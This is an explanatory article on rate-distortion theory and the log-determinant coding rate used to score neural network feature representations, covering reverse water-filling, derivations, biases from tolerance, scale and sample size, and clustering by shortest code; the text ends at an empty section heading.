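# Rate-distortion theory and lossy coding as a measure of representation quality in machine learning

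## What the rate-distortion function measures

Rate-distortion theory is the branch of information theory that determines the fewest bits that can describe data with no more than a set amount of error, which is the problem of lossy compression. Claude Shannon introduced the idea in 1948, in the paper that founded information theory, and proved its first theorem in 1959, as Cover and Thomas recount in *Elements of Information Theory* (1991). Engineers mostly use the theory as a benchmark for compressing sound, images and video. Since 2007, machine learning researchers have also used it to estimate how many bits a model's internal vectors would need, and they treat that number as evidence about how good the vectors are.

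A neural network that receives a photograph turns it, layer by layer, into a list of d numbers, with d often in the hundreds or thousands. This vector is the network's representation of the photograph, also called its features, and the later stages work from it alone. Passing m photographs through the network gives m vectors, which form the columns of a matrix Z. The usual way to judge these vectors is to train a classifier on them and measure its accuracy on new photographs. This takes labels and computing time, and the result depends on the classifier and the task. A score that depends only on Z would need no labels and less computing time, and with a suitable formula, researchers could also train a network to raise it.

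Many such scores start from the covariance of the features. If we subtract the mean vector from every column of Z, the covariance is Σ = ZZᵀ/m, a d × d matrix with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariances between pairs of coordinates elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are d perpendicular directions along which the features are uncorrelated. Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d ≥ 0, together called the spectrum, are the variances along those directions. Two coordinates that each have variance 1 and are always equal have the spectrum 2, 0, because all the points lie on one diagonal line and have no variance perpendicular to it. Zero eigenvalues are common. If there are fewer vectors than dimensions, some eigenvalues must be zero whatever the network, because m points cannot spread over more than m directions.

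### Entropy and where it fails

Shannon's entropy measures the information in a variable in bits. For a variable X that takes finitely many values with probabilities p, the entropy is H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p, the average number of bits per draw that the best lossless code uses in the long run. A variable with eight equally likely values has an entropy of 3 bits, and one with three values of probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼ has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. A fair coin toss shares 1 bit of mutual information with a perfect copy of itself and 0 bits with an unrelated toss.

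Features are vectors of real numbers, and an exact real number takes infinitely many bits. Information theorists therefore use differential entropy, h(Z) = −∫ p(z) log₂ p(z) dz, which keeps only a finite part of the bit count. If we divide the d-dimensional feature space into small cubes of side Δ and record only which cube each vector falls in, the entropy of that record is about h(Z) + d log₂(1/Δ). The second term grows without limit as the cubes shrink, but it is the same for every distribution with a density. Subtracting it leaves h(Z).

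The subtraction goes wrong when the features occupy a subspace of only k dimensions, with k smaller than d. The entropy of the record then grows as k log₂(1/Δ), the subtraction still removes d log₂(1/Δ), and the remainder runs off to minus infinity. For Gaussian features the failure is visible in the formula

h(Z) = ½ log₂((2πe)^d det Σ),

because the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and a single zero among them makes it zero. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, prove that the same divergence happens for low-dimensional distributions in general. Strictly speaking the density in the integral does not exist in such a case, and *Entropy and Source Coding for Integer-Dimensional Singular Random Variables* (2015) treats the differential entropy as undefined. As a score it is useless on either reading. Features that fill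 500 of 512 dimensions and features that fill two of them come out equal.

Differential entropy is also a poor measure when features have almost no variance in some direction. For two-dimensional Gaussian features with variances 1 and δ, it is 0.77 bits at δ = 0.01 and −5.87 bits at δ = 0.000001, and it falls by another bit each time δ shrinks by a factor of four. A direction with too little variance for any later computation to use therefore dominates the result. *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (2020) proposed a training objective built on coding rates, and used rate distortion instead of entropy because of such degenerate features.

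Rate-distortion theory requires a description to be accurate only to within a set tolerance. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* quotes Shannon's own reason for the theory, which was that with a continuous source people are interested "only in transmission to within a given tolerance". The description can then omit any direction whose whole variance is smaller than the tolerance, and exactly how small that variance is no longer matters.

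### Shannon's function and the coding theorem

Let Ẑ be the vector that a decoder produces in place of Z. The distortion is the mean squared error E‖Z − Ẑ‖², summed over the d coordinates of a vector. Information theorists usually call the limit on it D, and machine learning papers call it ε²; with D = ε² the allowance per coordinate is ε²/d. The rate-distortion function is

R(D) = min I(Z; Ẑ), over all p(ẑ|z) with E‖Z − Ẑ‖² ≤ D.

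The minimum is over all conditional distributions p(ẑ|z), which are all the ways, random or not, of assigning reconstructions to vectors. R(D) is the smallest mutual information between input and output among those that meet the error limit. Mutual information also works for features in a subspace, where differential entropy fails. The general definition of mutual information compares the joint distribution of Z and Ẑ with the distribution they would have if they were independent, and, as Buchanan and colleagues note, measure theory extends that comparison to variables without a density.

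Squared error can be a poor choice of distortion measure. Cover and Thomas give the example of a speech recording shifted slightly in time, which sounds practically the same to a listener but has a large squared error. Squared error may also suit features poorly because it weighs a given displacement equally in every direction, whether or not a later task depends on that direction.

The coding theorem connects R(D), so far only the solution to a minimisation problem, to actual codes. Suppose a source emits independent vectors from one distribution. An encoder collects n of them and sends one of 2^(nR) possible indices, which takes R bits per vector, and the decoder looks up n reconstructions under that index. For any rate above R(D), there are codes whose average distortion is arbitrarily close to D when n is large enough. No code with a rate below R(D) achieves average distortion D for any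 n. Cover and Thomas prove this for sources with finitely many values and a bounded distortion, and state that it extends to well-behaved continuous sources and to unbounded distortions such as squared error.

Their proof of the first half shows why mutual information appears. They fill a codebook with 2^(nR) sequences drawn at random from the distribution of Ẑ that solves the minimisation. The probability that any one entry is an acceptable substitute for a given source sequence is roughly 2^(−nI), where I is the mutual information. A codebook with noticeably more than 2^(nI) entries therefore almost certainly contains an acceptable match. Since random codebooks do well on average, at least one codebook must do well.

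This argument does not identify the good codebook or give a practical way to search one. At 2.4 bits per vector and blocks of 100 vectors, the codebook has more than 10⁷² entries. The theorem also concerns long blocks of independent draws, so R(D) is a limit rather than the size of a file that stores a particular set of m vectors. These restrictions matter less to a researcher who wants a score than to an engineer, because the researcher does not intend to transmit the features and needs the theorem only to interpret R(D).

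### One Gaussian coordinate

The Gaussian distribution with squared error is one of the few cases with a simple answer. For a single coordinate X with variance σ²,

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) for 0 < D ≤ σ², and R(D) = 0 for D > σ².

The proof derives a lower bound on the rate and then shows that an encoding achieves it. The mutual information equals h(X) − h(X|X̂), and h(X|X̂) cannot exceed the entropy of the error X − X̂. An error with mean square at most D has at most the entropy of a Gaussian with variance D, which is ½ log₂(2πeD). Subtracting this from h(X) = ½ log₂(2πeσ²) shows that every encoding has a rate of at least ½ log₂(σ²/D). To achieve this bound, let X̂ be Gaussian with variance σ² − D, and let X be X̂ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance D. Then X has variance σ², the mean squared error is exactly D, and both inequalities become equalities.

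With σ² = 4, an error of 1 requires 1 bit, an error of 0.5 requires 1.5 bits, and an error of 0.25 requires 2 bits. Each halving of the error takes another half bit. An error of 4 requires no bits, because a decoder that always outputs the mean achieves it. The rate depends only on the ratio σ²/D, so doubling the feature while keeping D fixed adds a full bit, even though rescaling by a known factor adds no information. Comparing the rates of two models therefore requires first fixing the scale of the features relative to the tolerance.

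The same case shows how much long blocks help. If each number is coded separately with one bit, the best code records its sign and reconstructs it as ±0.80σ. Cover and Thomas give the resulting error as 0.363σ², compared with a limit of 0.25σ² for long blocks at the same rate. In the limit of long blocks, an error of 0.363σ² needs only 0.73 bits per number. Long blocks help even though the numbers are independent, because coding each number separately produces a rectangular grid of reconstruction points, which covers a high-dimensional space inefficiently.

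### Dividing the error among directions

The d coordinates of a Gaussian feature vector are usually correlated. Rotating the vector so that the axes line up with the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix Σ makes the coordinates independent, with variances λ₁, …, λ_d. The rotation leaves squared distances unchanged, so it changes neither the error nor the rate. The total allowed error D can then be divided into shares D₁, …, D_d, one for each coordinate. A coordinate with λᵢ > 0 and Dᵢ ≤ λᵢ requires ½ log₂(λᵢ/Dᵢ) bits, and a coordinate with λᵢ = 0 requires none.

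Minimising the sum of these costs with a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint ΣDᵢ = D gives, in natural logarithms, the condition

−1/(2Dᵢ) + μ = 0,

which has the same solution Dᵢ = 1/(2μ) for every direction. The eigenvalue has dropped out. The reason is that a little extra error saves bits at the rate 1/(2Dᵢ), which depends on the error already present and on nothing else. If two directions had unequal shares, moving some error from the larger share to the smaller would lower the total bill.

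Equal shares are impossible once the common value exceeds some λᵢ, since a decoder that ignores a direction altogether makes an error of only λᵢ there. Such a direction takes the share λᵢ and receives no bits. The full rule, which Cover and Thomas credit to McDonald and Schultheiss, is

Dᵢ = min(κ, λᵢ), with κ chosen so that Σ min(κ, λᵢ) = D,

R(D) = ½ Σ log₂(λᵢ/κ), over the directions with λᵢ > κ.

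Information theorists call this reverse water-filling and κ the water level. Only directions whose variance exceeds κ require any bits. The sum of the shares increases continuously and strictly with κ until κ reaches the largest eigenvalue, as *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* (2026) points out for a more general problem, so κ is unique for any D below the total variance.

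Suppose a four-dimensional source has eigenvalues 4, 1, 0.25 and 0, and the total distortion allowed is 1. The fourth direction has no variance, so it contributes no error. Splitting the distortion equally among the other three would give each 0.333, which is more than the third direction's entire variance, so the third is assigned 0.25 and gets no bits. The remaining 0.75 is split equally between the first two directions, giving a water level of 0.375, which lies between 0.25 and 1 as required. The first direction needs ½ log₂(4/0.375) = 1.708 bits and the second ½ log₂(1/0.375) = 0.708, for a total of 2.415 bits per vector after rounding. An encoder that made the error in each direction proportional to its variance would need 3.59 bits for the same total error.

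The same spectrum at other tolerances:

| Total distortion D | Water level κ | Directions that receive bits | Bits per vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 4.983 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 2 | 2.415 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.596 |
| 5.25 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

R(D) never rises as D grows, and it is convex, so the first units of error allowed save the most bits. D also determines how many directions receive bits. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) works out the two extremes. When D is close to the total variance, only directions with the largest eigenvalue receive any bits, and when D is small, every direction with nonzero variance has the same error. In the example, all three directions with nonzero variance receive bits as long as D stays below 0.75. At D = 1, the third is missing from the decoded vectors. If two classes of photograph differed only along that direction,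 the decoded vectors would no longer distinguish them, and this loss could not be detected from the rate.

The rate-distortion function stays finite for the earlier example of two-dimensional features with variances 1 and δ. With a total distortion of 0.1, the rate is 1.74 bits at δ = 0.01 and 1.66 bits at δ = 0.000001. It is still 1.66 bits at δ = 0, where the differential entropy is minus infinity.

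### Features that are not Gaussian

The features of a neural network need not be Gaussian, but the Gaussian formula still gives an upper bound on the bits they require, because among all sources with the same covariance, the Gaussian needs the most bits at any given distortion. A proof for a single coordinate, in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, uses the encoding that is optimal for the Gaussian, which shrinks X by a fixed factor and adds Gaussian noise. The squared error of that encoding depends only on the variance of X, so it stays within the limit D for any source with variance σ². Its mutual information is greatest when X is Gaussian, so any other source needs at most ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits. The argument carries over to vectors, with the covariance in place of the variance.

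The notes also give a lower bound, which is below the Gaussian rate by the relative entropy (a measure of the difference between two distributions) between the source and a Gaussian of equal variance. For a uniform distribution this gap is about 0.25 bits, so the Gaussian formula is a fair guide. For other sources the formula can greatly overestimate the rate. For example, a coordinate that takes only the values +σ and −σ, with equal probability, can be described exactly with 1 bit, but the Gaussian formula gives 3.32 bits at D = σ²/100, and this figure grows without limit as D shrinks. Features that form a few tight clusters are much more like this example than like a Gaussian, so for them the formula is an upper bound that may be well above the true rate.

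The true rate can seldom be derived analytically. Xu, Huang and You (2026), in *A Constructive Theory of Closed-Form Rate-Distortion Functions*, observe that closed-form solutions still depend largely on particular pairings of source and distortion measure, such as a Laplace source with absolute error. Even a uniform source with squared error is nontrivial.

The standard numerical method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts from a guess r(ẑ) at the distribution of reconstructions and computes the best encoding for that guess, which sends z to ẑ with probability proportional to r(ẑ)·exp(−s‖z − ẑ‖²). The distribution of reconstructions that this encoding produces then replaces the guess, and the two steps repeat. Csiszár proved that the procedure converges to R(D), and varying the constant s traces out the whole curve. In this form the algorithm needs a finite list of possible vectors.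 A grid with ten points per axis has 100 points in two dimensions and 10⁵¹² in 512, so a direct calculation for the features of a modern network is infeasible.

Another reason Buchanan and colleagues want an explicit formula is that, unlike a number from a numerical routine, it makes it easy to work out how the features should change to improve the representation. They therefore start with the Gaussian, whose rate the log-determinant formula approximates.

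## How the log-determinant counts bits

Ma, Derksen and colleagues (2006), in *Segmentation of Multivariate Mixed Data via Lossy Data Coding and Compression*, derived an explicit formula that needs only the features and a tolerance. For m vectors of dimension d with mean zero, collected in Z, and an allowed squared error of ε² per vector, it is

R = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(mε²)) ZZᵀ),

in bits per vector. Machine learning papers call R the coding rate. It takes one matrix product and one determinant to compute, without labels or an iterative search. Ma and colleagues wanted it for comparing ways of splitting a dataset into groups, and they derived it twice, first from volumes and then from the digits needed to write down a factorised matrix.

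### Counting balls

If a region holds N balls of radius ε, recording which ball contains a vector takes log₂ N bits and locates the vector to within ε. The first derivation estimates N by dividing the volume of the region the data occupy by the volume of one ball.

An allowance of ε² per vector is ε²/d per coordinate. Ma and colleagues model the decoded vector as the original plus independent Gaussian noise of that variance,

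ẑ = z + w, with w ~ N(0, (ε²/d) I).

The noise vector w has expected squared length d · ε²/d = ε². In high dimensions, almost all such vectors have length close to ε, so the noise around a data vector behaves much like a ball of radius ε. Because the noise is independent of the data, their covariances add, so the noisy vectors have covariance ZZᵀ/m + (ε²/d) I.

Vectors with a given covariance lie mostly within an ellipsoid whose semi-axes are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Its volume is proportional to the product of the semi-axes, which is the square root of the determinant. The constant of proportionality depends only on d, so it cancels when we divide the volume of the noisy data by that of the noise:

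N ≈ √det(ZZᵀ/m + (ε²/d) I) / √det((ε²/d) I) = √det(I + (d/(mε²)) ZZᵀ).

The logarithm of N is the coding rate, and the factor ½ comes from the square root.

If two-dimensional features have variances 15 and 3 and the tolerance is ε² = 2, the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate and the noisy data have variances 16 and 4. The ratio of the noisy data's volume to the noise's volume is √64 = 8, so the rate is 3 bits. If the second variance is 0 instead of 3, the noisy variances are 16 and 1, the ratio is 4 and the rate is 2 bits. The original data then have zero volume, so their differential entropy is minus infinity, but the rate stays finite because the added noise gives the data some thickness in the empty direction.

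The argument is heuristic because balls that do not overlap leave gaps and balls that cover a region must overlap, so the ratio of volumes is not exactly the number of either. Ma and colleagues describe the result as accurate only for many samples and a small error, and note that it does not provide a working coding scheme. Buchanan and colleagues prove part of the idea. If the data lie in a closed and bounded region, the rate-distortion function is at most log₂ of the smallest number of ε-balls that cover the region, since an encoder can send the index of a ball containing the data point and the decoder can output the ball's centre. They also prove a lower bound that matches up to a term proportional to the dimension, but only for uniform distributions on spheres in mutually perpendicular subspaces. The theorem does not establish the log-determinant formula, because the formula counts balls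 in an ellipsoid with the covariance of the data, which can be far larger than the region where the data lie.

The coding rate is exactly the rate-distortion function, at distortion ε², of a Gaussian source with the covariance of the noisy data, which Ma and colleagues call the regularised source. Every eigenvalue of that covariance is at least ε²/d, so reverse water-filling, the rule that divides the allowed error among the directions, gives each direction the same error, ε²/d. For the original data, the formula is an approximation.

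### Counting digits

The second derivation starts from a finite set of vectors and assumes no distribution. The singular value decomposition factors the data as Z = UB, where the columns of U are the d principal directions and B holds the coordinates of the m vectors along them. An encoder can store rounded versions of U and B, and the decoder multiplies them. For small rounding errors δU and δB, the error in Z is approximately δU·B + U·δB.

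An error in B causes an error of the same size in Z, because U only rotates. An error in the j-th column of U is multiplied by the coordinates along that column's direction, so directions with more variance need more precise entries. Ma and colleagues therefore round the coordinates to within ±ε/√d and the entries of column j to within ±ε/(d√λⱼ), where λⱼ is the variance along direction j. If the rounding errors are uniform within those limits, each matrix contributes a mean squared error of ε²/3 per vector, for a total of 2ε²/3, which is within the allowance.

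For a number b stored to precision δ they count ½ log₂(1 + (b/δ)²) bits, which comes to 3.33 bits when b is ten times δ. The logarithm is concave, so the average of this cost over the m coordinates along direction i is at most the cost at their average square, λᵢ:

Σⱼ ½ log₂(1 + d bᵢⱼ²/ε²) ≤ (m/2) log₂(1 + dλᵢ/ε²).

Summed over the d directions, the right-hand side is mR. The same inequality applied to the d² entries of U, whose columns have length 1, gives dR. The total is the coding length,

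L = (m + d) R.

The first part, mR, encodes the vectors. The second part, dR, encodes the codebook, because the decoder cannot use the coordinates without knowing the principal directions. A sender and receiver who already share the codebook need only mR bits. With 1,000 vectors of dimension 128, the codebook adds 12.8% to the bits used for the vectors, and with 20 vectors it takes 6.4 times as many bits as the vectors do. The length per vector, L/m, approaches R as m grows, so R alone is adequate for a large sample. The grouping algorithm of Ma and colleagues needs all of L because it begins with single vectors. If the data have a nonzero mean μ, Ma and colleagues subtract it first and add (d/2) log₂(1 + ‖μ‖²/ε²) bits to store it.

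Ma and colleagues present L as an upper bound for any finite set of vectors, but their count is idealised. They count b as taking roughly the logarithm of the number of rounding cells between −|b| and |b|, so a decoder would have to know |b| already to tell how many bits to read. The count for a single number can also be a fraction of a bit. L is therefore safer to treat as an estimate of the code length than as a guarantee about the size of a file. Still, the derivation reaches the formula without assuming a Gaussian source.

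### Eigenvalues and noisy copies

A determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so the coding rate is a sum over the spectrum:

R = ½ Σ log₂(1 + dλᵢ/ε²).

The ratio dλᵢ/ε² compares the variance along a direction with the variance of the noise. A direction requires no bits when the ratio is 0, half a bit when it is 1, one bit when it is 3, and two bits when it is 15.

R depends only on the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, so rotating the features doesn't change it. ZZᵀ and ZᵀZ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so we can replace one with the other in the formula. For 20 vectors of dimension 4,096, this reduces a 4,096 × 4,096 determinant to a 20 × 20 one. The entries of ZᵀZ are the inner products between pairs of vectors, so R depends on the features only through these inner products.

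For a Gaussian source the coding rate is also the mutual information between a feature vector and its noisy copy. Writing Z for a random feature vector and W for the noise,

I(Z; Z + W) = h(Z + W) − h(W),

because once Z is known, only the noise remains uncertain. Both terms are finite even if Z lies in a subspace. Substituting the Gaussian entropy formula for each of them gives ½ log₂ of the ratio of the two determinants, which is R. Ma and colleagues point out that engineers use an expression of the same form for the capacity of a wireless link with several transmitters and receivers, meaning the highest rate at which information can pass through its noise.

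The mutual information also shows that the coding rate is an upper bound on the rate-distortion function of a Gaussian source. Adding the noise is one permitted way to describe Z with a mean squared error of ε², and the rate-distortion function is the minimum over all permitted ways. Other sources with the same covariance need no more bits than the Gaussian, so the bound holds for them too.

### The excess over the exact rate

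For the four-dimensional Gaussian source with eigenvalues 4, 1, 0.25 and 0 and an allowed distortion of 1, the exact rate is 2.415 bits. The coding rate is ½ log₂ 17 + ½ log₂ 5 + ½ log₂ 2 = 3.705 bits. It includes 0.5 bits for the third direction, which gets none under reverse water-filling. It is also higher for the first two directions, at 2.044 and 1.161 bits instead of 1.708 and 0.708. At other allowed distortions, the two rates compare as follows.

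| Distortion ε² | Coding rate (bits) | Exact rate (bits) | Excess (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 17.950 | 17.326 | 0.624 |
| 0.3 | 5.860 | 4.983 | 0.877 |
| 1 | 3.705 | 2.415 | 1.290 |
| 3 | 2.150 | 0.596 | 1.554 |
| 5.25 | 1.543 | 0 | 1.543 |

For a Gaussian source the excess is never more than half a bit per dimension. Let Dᵢ be the share of the error that reverse water-filling gives to direction i, so that the exact rate is ½ Σ log₂(λᵢ/Dᵢ) over the directions with variance. Subtracting it from the coding rate gives

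excess = ½ Σ log₂(Dᵢ/λᵢ + dDᵢ/ε²) ≤ ½ Σ log₂(1 + dDᵢ/ε²),

since no share exceeds the variance of its direction. Directions without variance have Dᵢ = 0 and add nothing to the last sum, so we can extend it to all d directions. By the concavity of the logarithm, it is then at most d times the value at the average share:

½ Σ log₂(1 + dDᵢ/ε²) ≤ (d/2) log₂(1 + ΣDᵢ/ε²) ≤ (d/2) log₂ 2 = d/2.

The last step holds because the shares add up to at most ε². No smaller bound holds for every spectrum. If all d eigenvalues equal ε²/d, the total variance is ε² and the exact rate is zero, but the formula gives half a bit for each direction.

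When all d eigenvalues are positive, the excess vanishes as ε shrinks, because each Dᵢ is then ε²/d and Dᵢ/λᵢ tends to zero. When the features occupy only r of the d directions, some excess remains. The noise in the formula covers all d directions, but a decoder that knows the subspace can delete the part outside it, which leaves an error of only rε²/d. The formula therefore counts bits for more precision than an error of ε² requires. Reducing the error by a factor of d/r in each of r directions takes (r/2) log₂(d/r) bits, and the excess tends to this value as ε goes to zero. The limit is 0.623 bits in the four-dimensional example, where r = 3, and 18.4 bits for ten directions out of 128. For a fixed large d, the limit is greatest when r is near d/e, or 37% of d, where it is about 0.27 bits per dimension.

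Ma and colleagues call the formula tight when ε is small relative to the eigenvalues, which is correct for a covariance of full rank. For features in a subspace, the case that motivated the formula, its excess over the exact rate approaches a constant as ε shrinks, and becomes negligible only relative to the rate, which grows without limit. This limiting excess depends only on rank and dimension, so it does not affect the order of representations that share both, but it can distort comparisons between those that differ in either. For example, appending coordinates that are always zero raises a representation's coding rate without changing its exact rate. In the four-dimensional example, removing the coordinate without variance lowers d to 3 and the coding rate from 3.705 to 3.254 bits, while the exact rate remains 2.415.

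### The error that the formula really pays for

*Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, which introduced the training objective built on coding rates, used 128-dimensional features of unit length with ε² = 0.5 in its experiments. If such features are approximately Gaussian and spread equally in all directions, each eigenvalue λᵢ is 1/128. The ratio dλᵢ/ε² is then 2 in every direction, and the coding rate is 64 log₂ 3, or about 101 bits. The exact rate at the same distortion is 64 log₂ 2 = 64 bits, so the coding-rate formula overstates it by more than half.

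Much of the difference disappears if we ask what error those 101 bits could achieve. The noisy copy has a squared error of ε², but a decoder can improve on it by shrinking coordinate i by the factor λᵢ/(λᵢ + ε²/d). This needs no further bits, and it lowers the error to

Σ λᵢ/(1 + dλᵢ/ε²).

For the 128-dimensional features this is 1/3, and the exact rate at a distortion of 1/3 is also 64 log₂ 3. The formula therefore gives the exact rate for a smaller distortion than the one specified.

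Harbuzova, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Price of metric universality in vector quantization is at most 0.11 bit*, show that something close to this is true for every spectrum. They study storing a language model's weights at low precision with one codebook that works for inputs with any covariance. The best rate and error they can guarantee for such a codebook are given by the log-determinant sum and the reduced error above. They prove that at the reduced error, the sum exceeds the exact Gaussian rate by at most 0.11 bits per dimension. The gap is zero when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. In the four-dimensional example, the exact rate at the reduced error of 0.560 is 3.631 bits, so the coding rate of 3.705 bits is 0.074 bits too high in total.

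Comparing two representations at the same ε still means comparing them at different errors, because the reduced error depends on the spectrum. If the unit-length features all lay along a single line, with variance 1, the coding rate would be ½ log₂ 257, or 4.0 bits, and the reduced error would be 0.004 instead of 0.333. The exact rate at a distortion of 0.5 would be half a bit. The formula gives 4 and 101 bits for these two extreme cases, while the exact function gives 0.5 and 64.

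Rate estimates that rely on added noise are also too high in working compressors. *DCKV* (2026) compresses the intermediate vectors that a language model keeps in memory for its prompt. The compressor rounds its coefficients, but the rate estimate used in training replaces the rounding with uniform noise. In one set of training runs, this estimate exceeded the rate measured with real rounding by 13% to 45%. The excess comes from coefficients that nearly always round to zero. As their spread shrinks, their true rate falls exponentially, but the estimate falls only about linearly. For a coefficient that rounds to a nonzero value 8.2% of the time, the estimate is 0.730 bits and the true rate is 0.496 bits. DCKV uses uniform noise and rounds one number at a time, so these figures do not apply to the coding rate, but the mechanism is similar. The log-determinant formula assigns about 0.72 dλᵢ/ε²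 bits to a direction whose variance is far below that of the noise, whereas reverse water-filling gives it no bits and only sets aside a little of the error allowance for it.

This excess is useful in training because the coding rate rises with every eigenvalue, however small the total variance is. The exact rate is zero for all features whose total variance is at most ε², so an objective based on it would be flat there and could not guide training.

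### What the tolerance decides

Changing the tolerance ε can reverse the ranking of two representations as well as change their scores. Suppose a researcher takes a higher coding rate as a sign that features make better use of the space, and compares two three-dimensional representations, each with a total variance of 1. The first has the spectrum 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, and the second has 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. At ε² = 0.5, the first has the higher rate, 2.03 bits against 1.95. At ε² = 0.001, the second does, with 13.85 bits against 13.01.

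Multiplying out the determinants shows why. With x = d/ε² = 3/ε², they are

1 + x + 0.2549x² + 0.00245x³ for the first spectrum, and

1 + x + 0.17x² + 0.008x³ for the second.

The coefficient of x is the total variance, that of x² is the sum of the products of pairs of eigenvalues, and that of x³ is the product of all three. The first representation has two strong directions, so its x² coefficient is larger than the second's. Its third direction is very weak, so its x³ coefficient is smaller. At a loose tolerance, x is small and the difference in the x² terms outweighs the difference in the x³ terms. At a strict tolerance, x is large and the difference in the x³ terms is greater. The two rates are equal at x = 15.3, or ε² = 0.196.

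The exact rate-distortion function also puts the first spectrum ahead at ε² = 0.5 and the second ahead at 0.001, with the order changing at about 0.199. The reversal is therefore a property of lossy description rather than of the formula. The formula and the exact function give different orders only when ε² is between 0.196 and 0.199.

When ε² is very large, the score R is approximately d/(2ε² ln 2) times the total variance, and how the variance is distributed hardly matters. When ε² is very small, R is approximately (r/2) log₂(d/ε²) plus half the sum of log₂ λᵢ over the r nonzero eigenvalues. As ε² shrinks, a representation with one more nonzero eigenvalue therefore eventually scores higher, even if that eigenvalue is only numerical noise. Between these extremes, ε sets roughly how much variance a direction must have before it adds appreciably to the score. The theory does not determine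 the right value of ε for a given classifier, so it has to be chosen from the precision of a later computation or by experiment.

### Scale and other linear maps

Multiplying all features by a constant c has the same effect on R as dividing ε by c. Doubling the length of the 128-dimensional unit-length features raises each ratio dλᵢ/ε² from 2 to 8, and the coding rate from 101 to 203 bits. *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* notes that its objective, the rate reduction (the coding rate of all features minus the weighted average of the groups' rates), also grows with the scale of the features. Without a constraint on scale, a network could raise this objective indefinitely by making its outputs larger, so the paper either gives every feature vector length 1 or fixes the sum of the squared lengths in each class.

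Once all vectors have length 1, the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ/m add up to 1, and R lies between

½ log₂(1 + d/ε²) and (d/2) log₂(1 + 1/ε²).

With d = 128 and ε² = 0.5, the limits are 4.0 and 101.4 bits. The lower limit applies when all the vectors lie on one line through the origin, including when a network maps every input to the same vector. Such a collapse leaves no differences to encode, but the formula still gives 4.0 bits unless we first subtract the mean, which reduces the result to zero. Programs also use different logarithm bases. With natural logarithms, the upper limit is 70.3 nats, where one nat is 1.443 bits.

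Even with the length or the total variance fixed, other linear maps can change the coding rate. For the earlier spectrum of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, multiplying the first coordinate by 0.645 and the other two by 1.826 makes all three variances 1/3. The total is still 1, but at ε² = 0.5 the coding rate rises from 1.95 to 2.38 bits. The map is invertible, so the new features carry the same information about the inputs, and a linear classifier without a penalty on its weights can draw the same boundaries. The map does change the size of the differences between vectors relative to the tolerance. This matters if a later stage adds noise or rounds its inputs. Otherwise, a higher coding rate may reflect only the choice of coordinates.

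### Small samples

In practice we estimate the covariance from a sample of m vectors, and the coding rate of the sample is on average too low. This is because log det(I + (d/ε²)Σ) is a concave function of the covariance matrix Σ, so by Jensen's inequality its average over random samples is at most its value at the average covariance. If the vectors are independent draws and their true mean is zero, the average of ZZᵀ/m is the true covariance, so the expected coding rate of the sample is at most that of the source. Subtracting the sample mean lowers the estimate slightly further.

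Even when the true eigenvalues are all equal, those of a sample vary around the common value, and unequal eigenvalues give a lower coding rate than equal ones with the same sum. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of large random covariance matrices, gives the size of the effect. For features spread equally over 128 dimensions, at ε² = 0.5, the source has a coding rate of 101.4 bits, while samples average about 98.8 bits with 1,000 vectors and about 82 bits with 128 vectors.

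The bias is largest when there are fewer vectors than dimensions. At the same setting, twenty vectors of length 1 have a rate of at most 10 log₂ 13.8, or 37.9 bits, which they reach when they are mutually perpendicular. The larger of two groups will therefore tend to have the higher rate even if both come from the same distribution. Using equal sample sizes removes the bias from the comparison, but each rate is still biased.

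### Features in clusters

The excess is guaranteed to be at most half a bit per dimension only for Gaussian sources. One bit exactly describes a source that takes only the values +1 and −1, but at ε² = 0.0001 the formula gives ½ log₂ 10,001, or 6.6 bits.

In high dimensions the error can be much larger, even at a loose tolerance. Suppose that each feature vector is equally likely to be any of the 256 unit vectors that point in the positive or negative direction along one of 128 coordinate axes. An 8-bit index then identifies the vector exactly. The mean is zero and every eigenvalue of the covariance is 1/128, so at ε² = 0.5 the coding rate is 101 bits. Features spread evenly over the whole sphere have the same spectrum and therefore the same rate, although the 256 tight clusters would be far easier to classify.

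In terms of the first derivation, 256 small balls cover all the places where these vectors occur, but the formula counts the balls that would fill the surrounding ellipsoid. Ma and colleagues intended the formula for data made up of several groups, each roughly Gaussian or confined to a subspace, and they apply it to each group separately. If we split the source of +1s and −1s into its two values, neither group has any variance. Apart from a fixed number of bits for storing the two means, the description then takes one bit per value, to identify its group.

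## Grouping data by the shortest code

Clustering means dividing data into groups without labels. In 2006 the usual approach was to fit a statistical model to the data, with one component for each group, and to choose the number of groups by a separate criterion. Ma and colleagues instead scored a proposed division by the number of bits needed to store the data once they are divided, and looked for the division with the shortest code. For m vectors in k groups Z₁, …, Z_k of sizes m₁, …, m_k, the segmented coding length is

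L_s = Σ [(m_j + d) R(Z_j) + m_j log₂(m/m_j)].

The first term is the coding length of group j, including its codebook. The second term is the number of bits needed to label each vector with its group, so that the decoder can use the right codebook. A label takes 1 bit for a vector in a group that holds half the data and 3 bits for one in a group that holds an eighth.

The score must include the bits for the codebooks and labels to be useful for choosing a division. The log-determinant is concave, so the average rate of the groups, weighted by size, never exceeds the rate of the undivided data. Without those extra bits, dividing further would never lengthen the code, and putting every vector in its own group would always be among the best answers. Rate reduction can omit both sets of bits when the labels fix the groups in advance.

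### When a split saves bits

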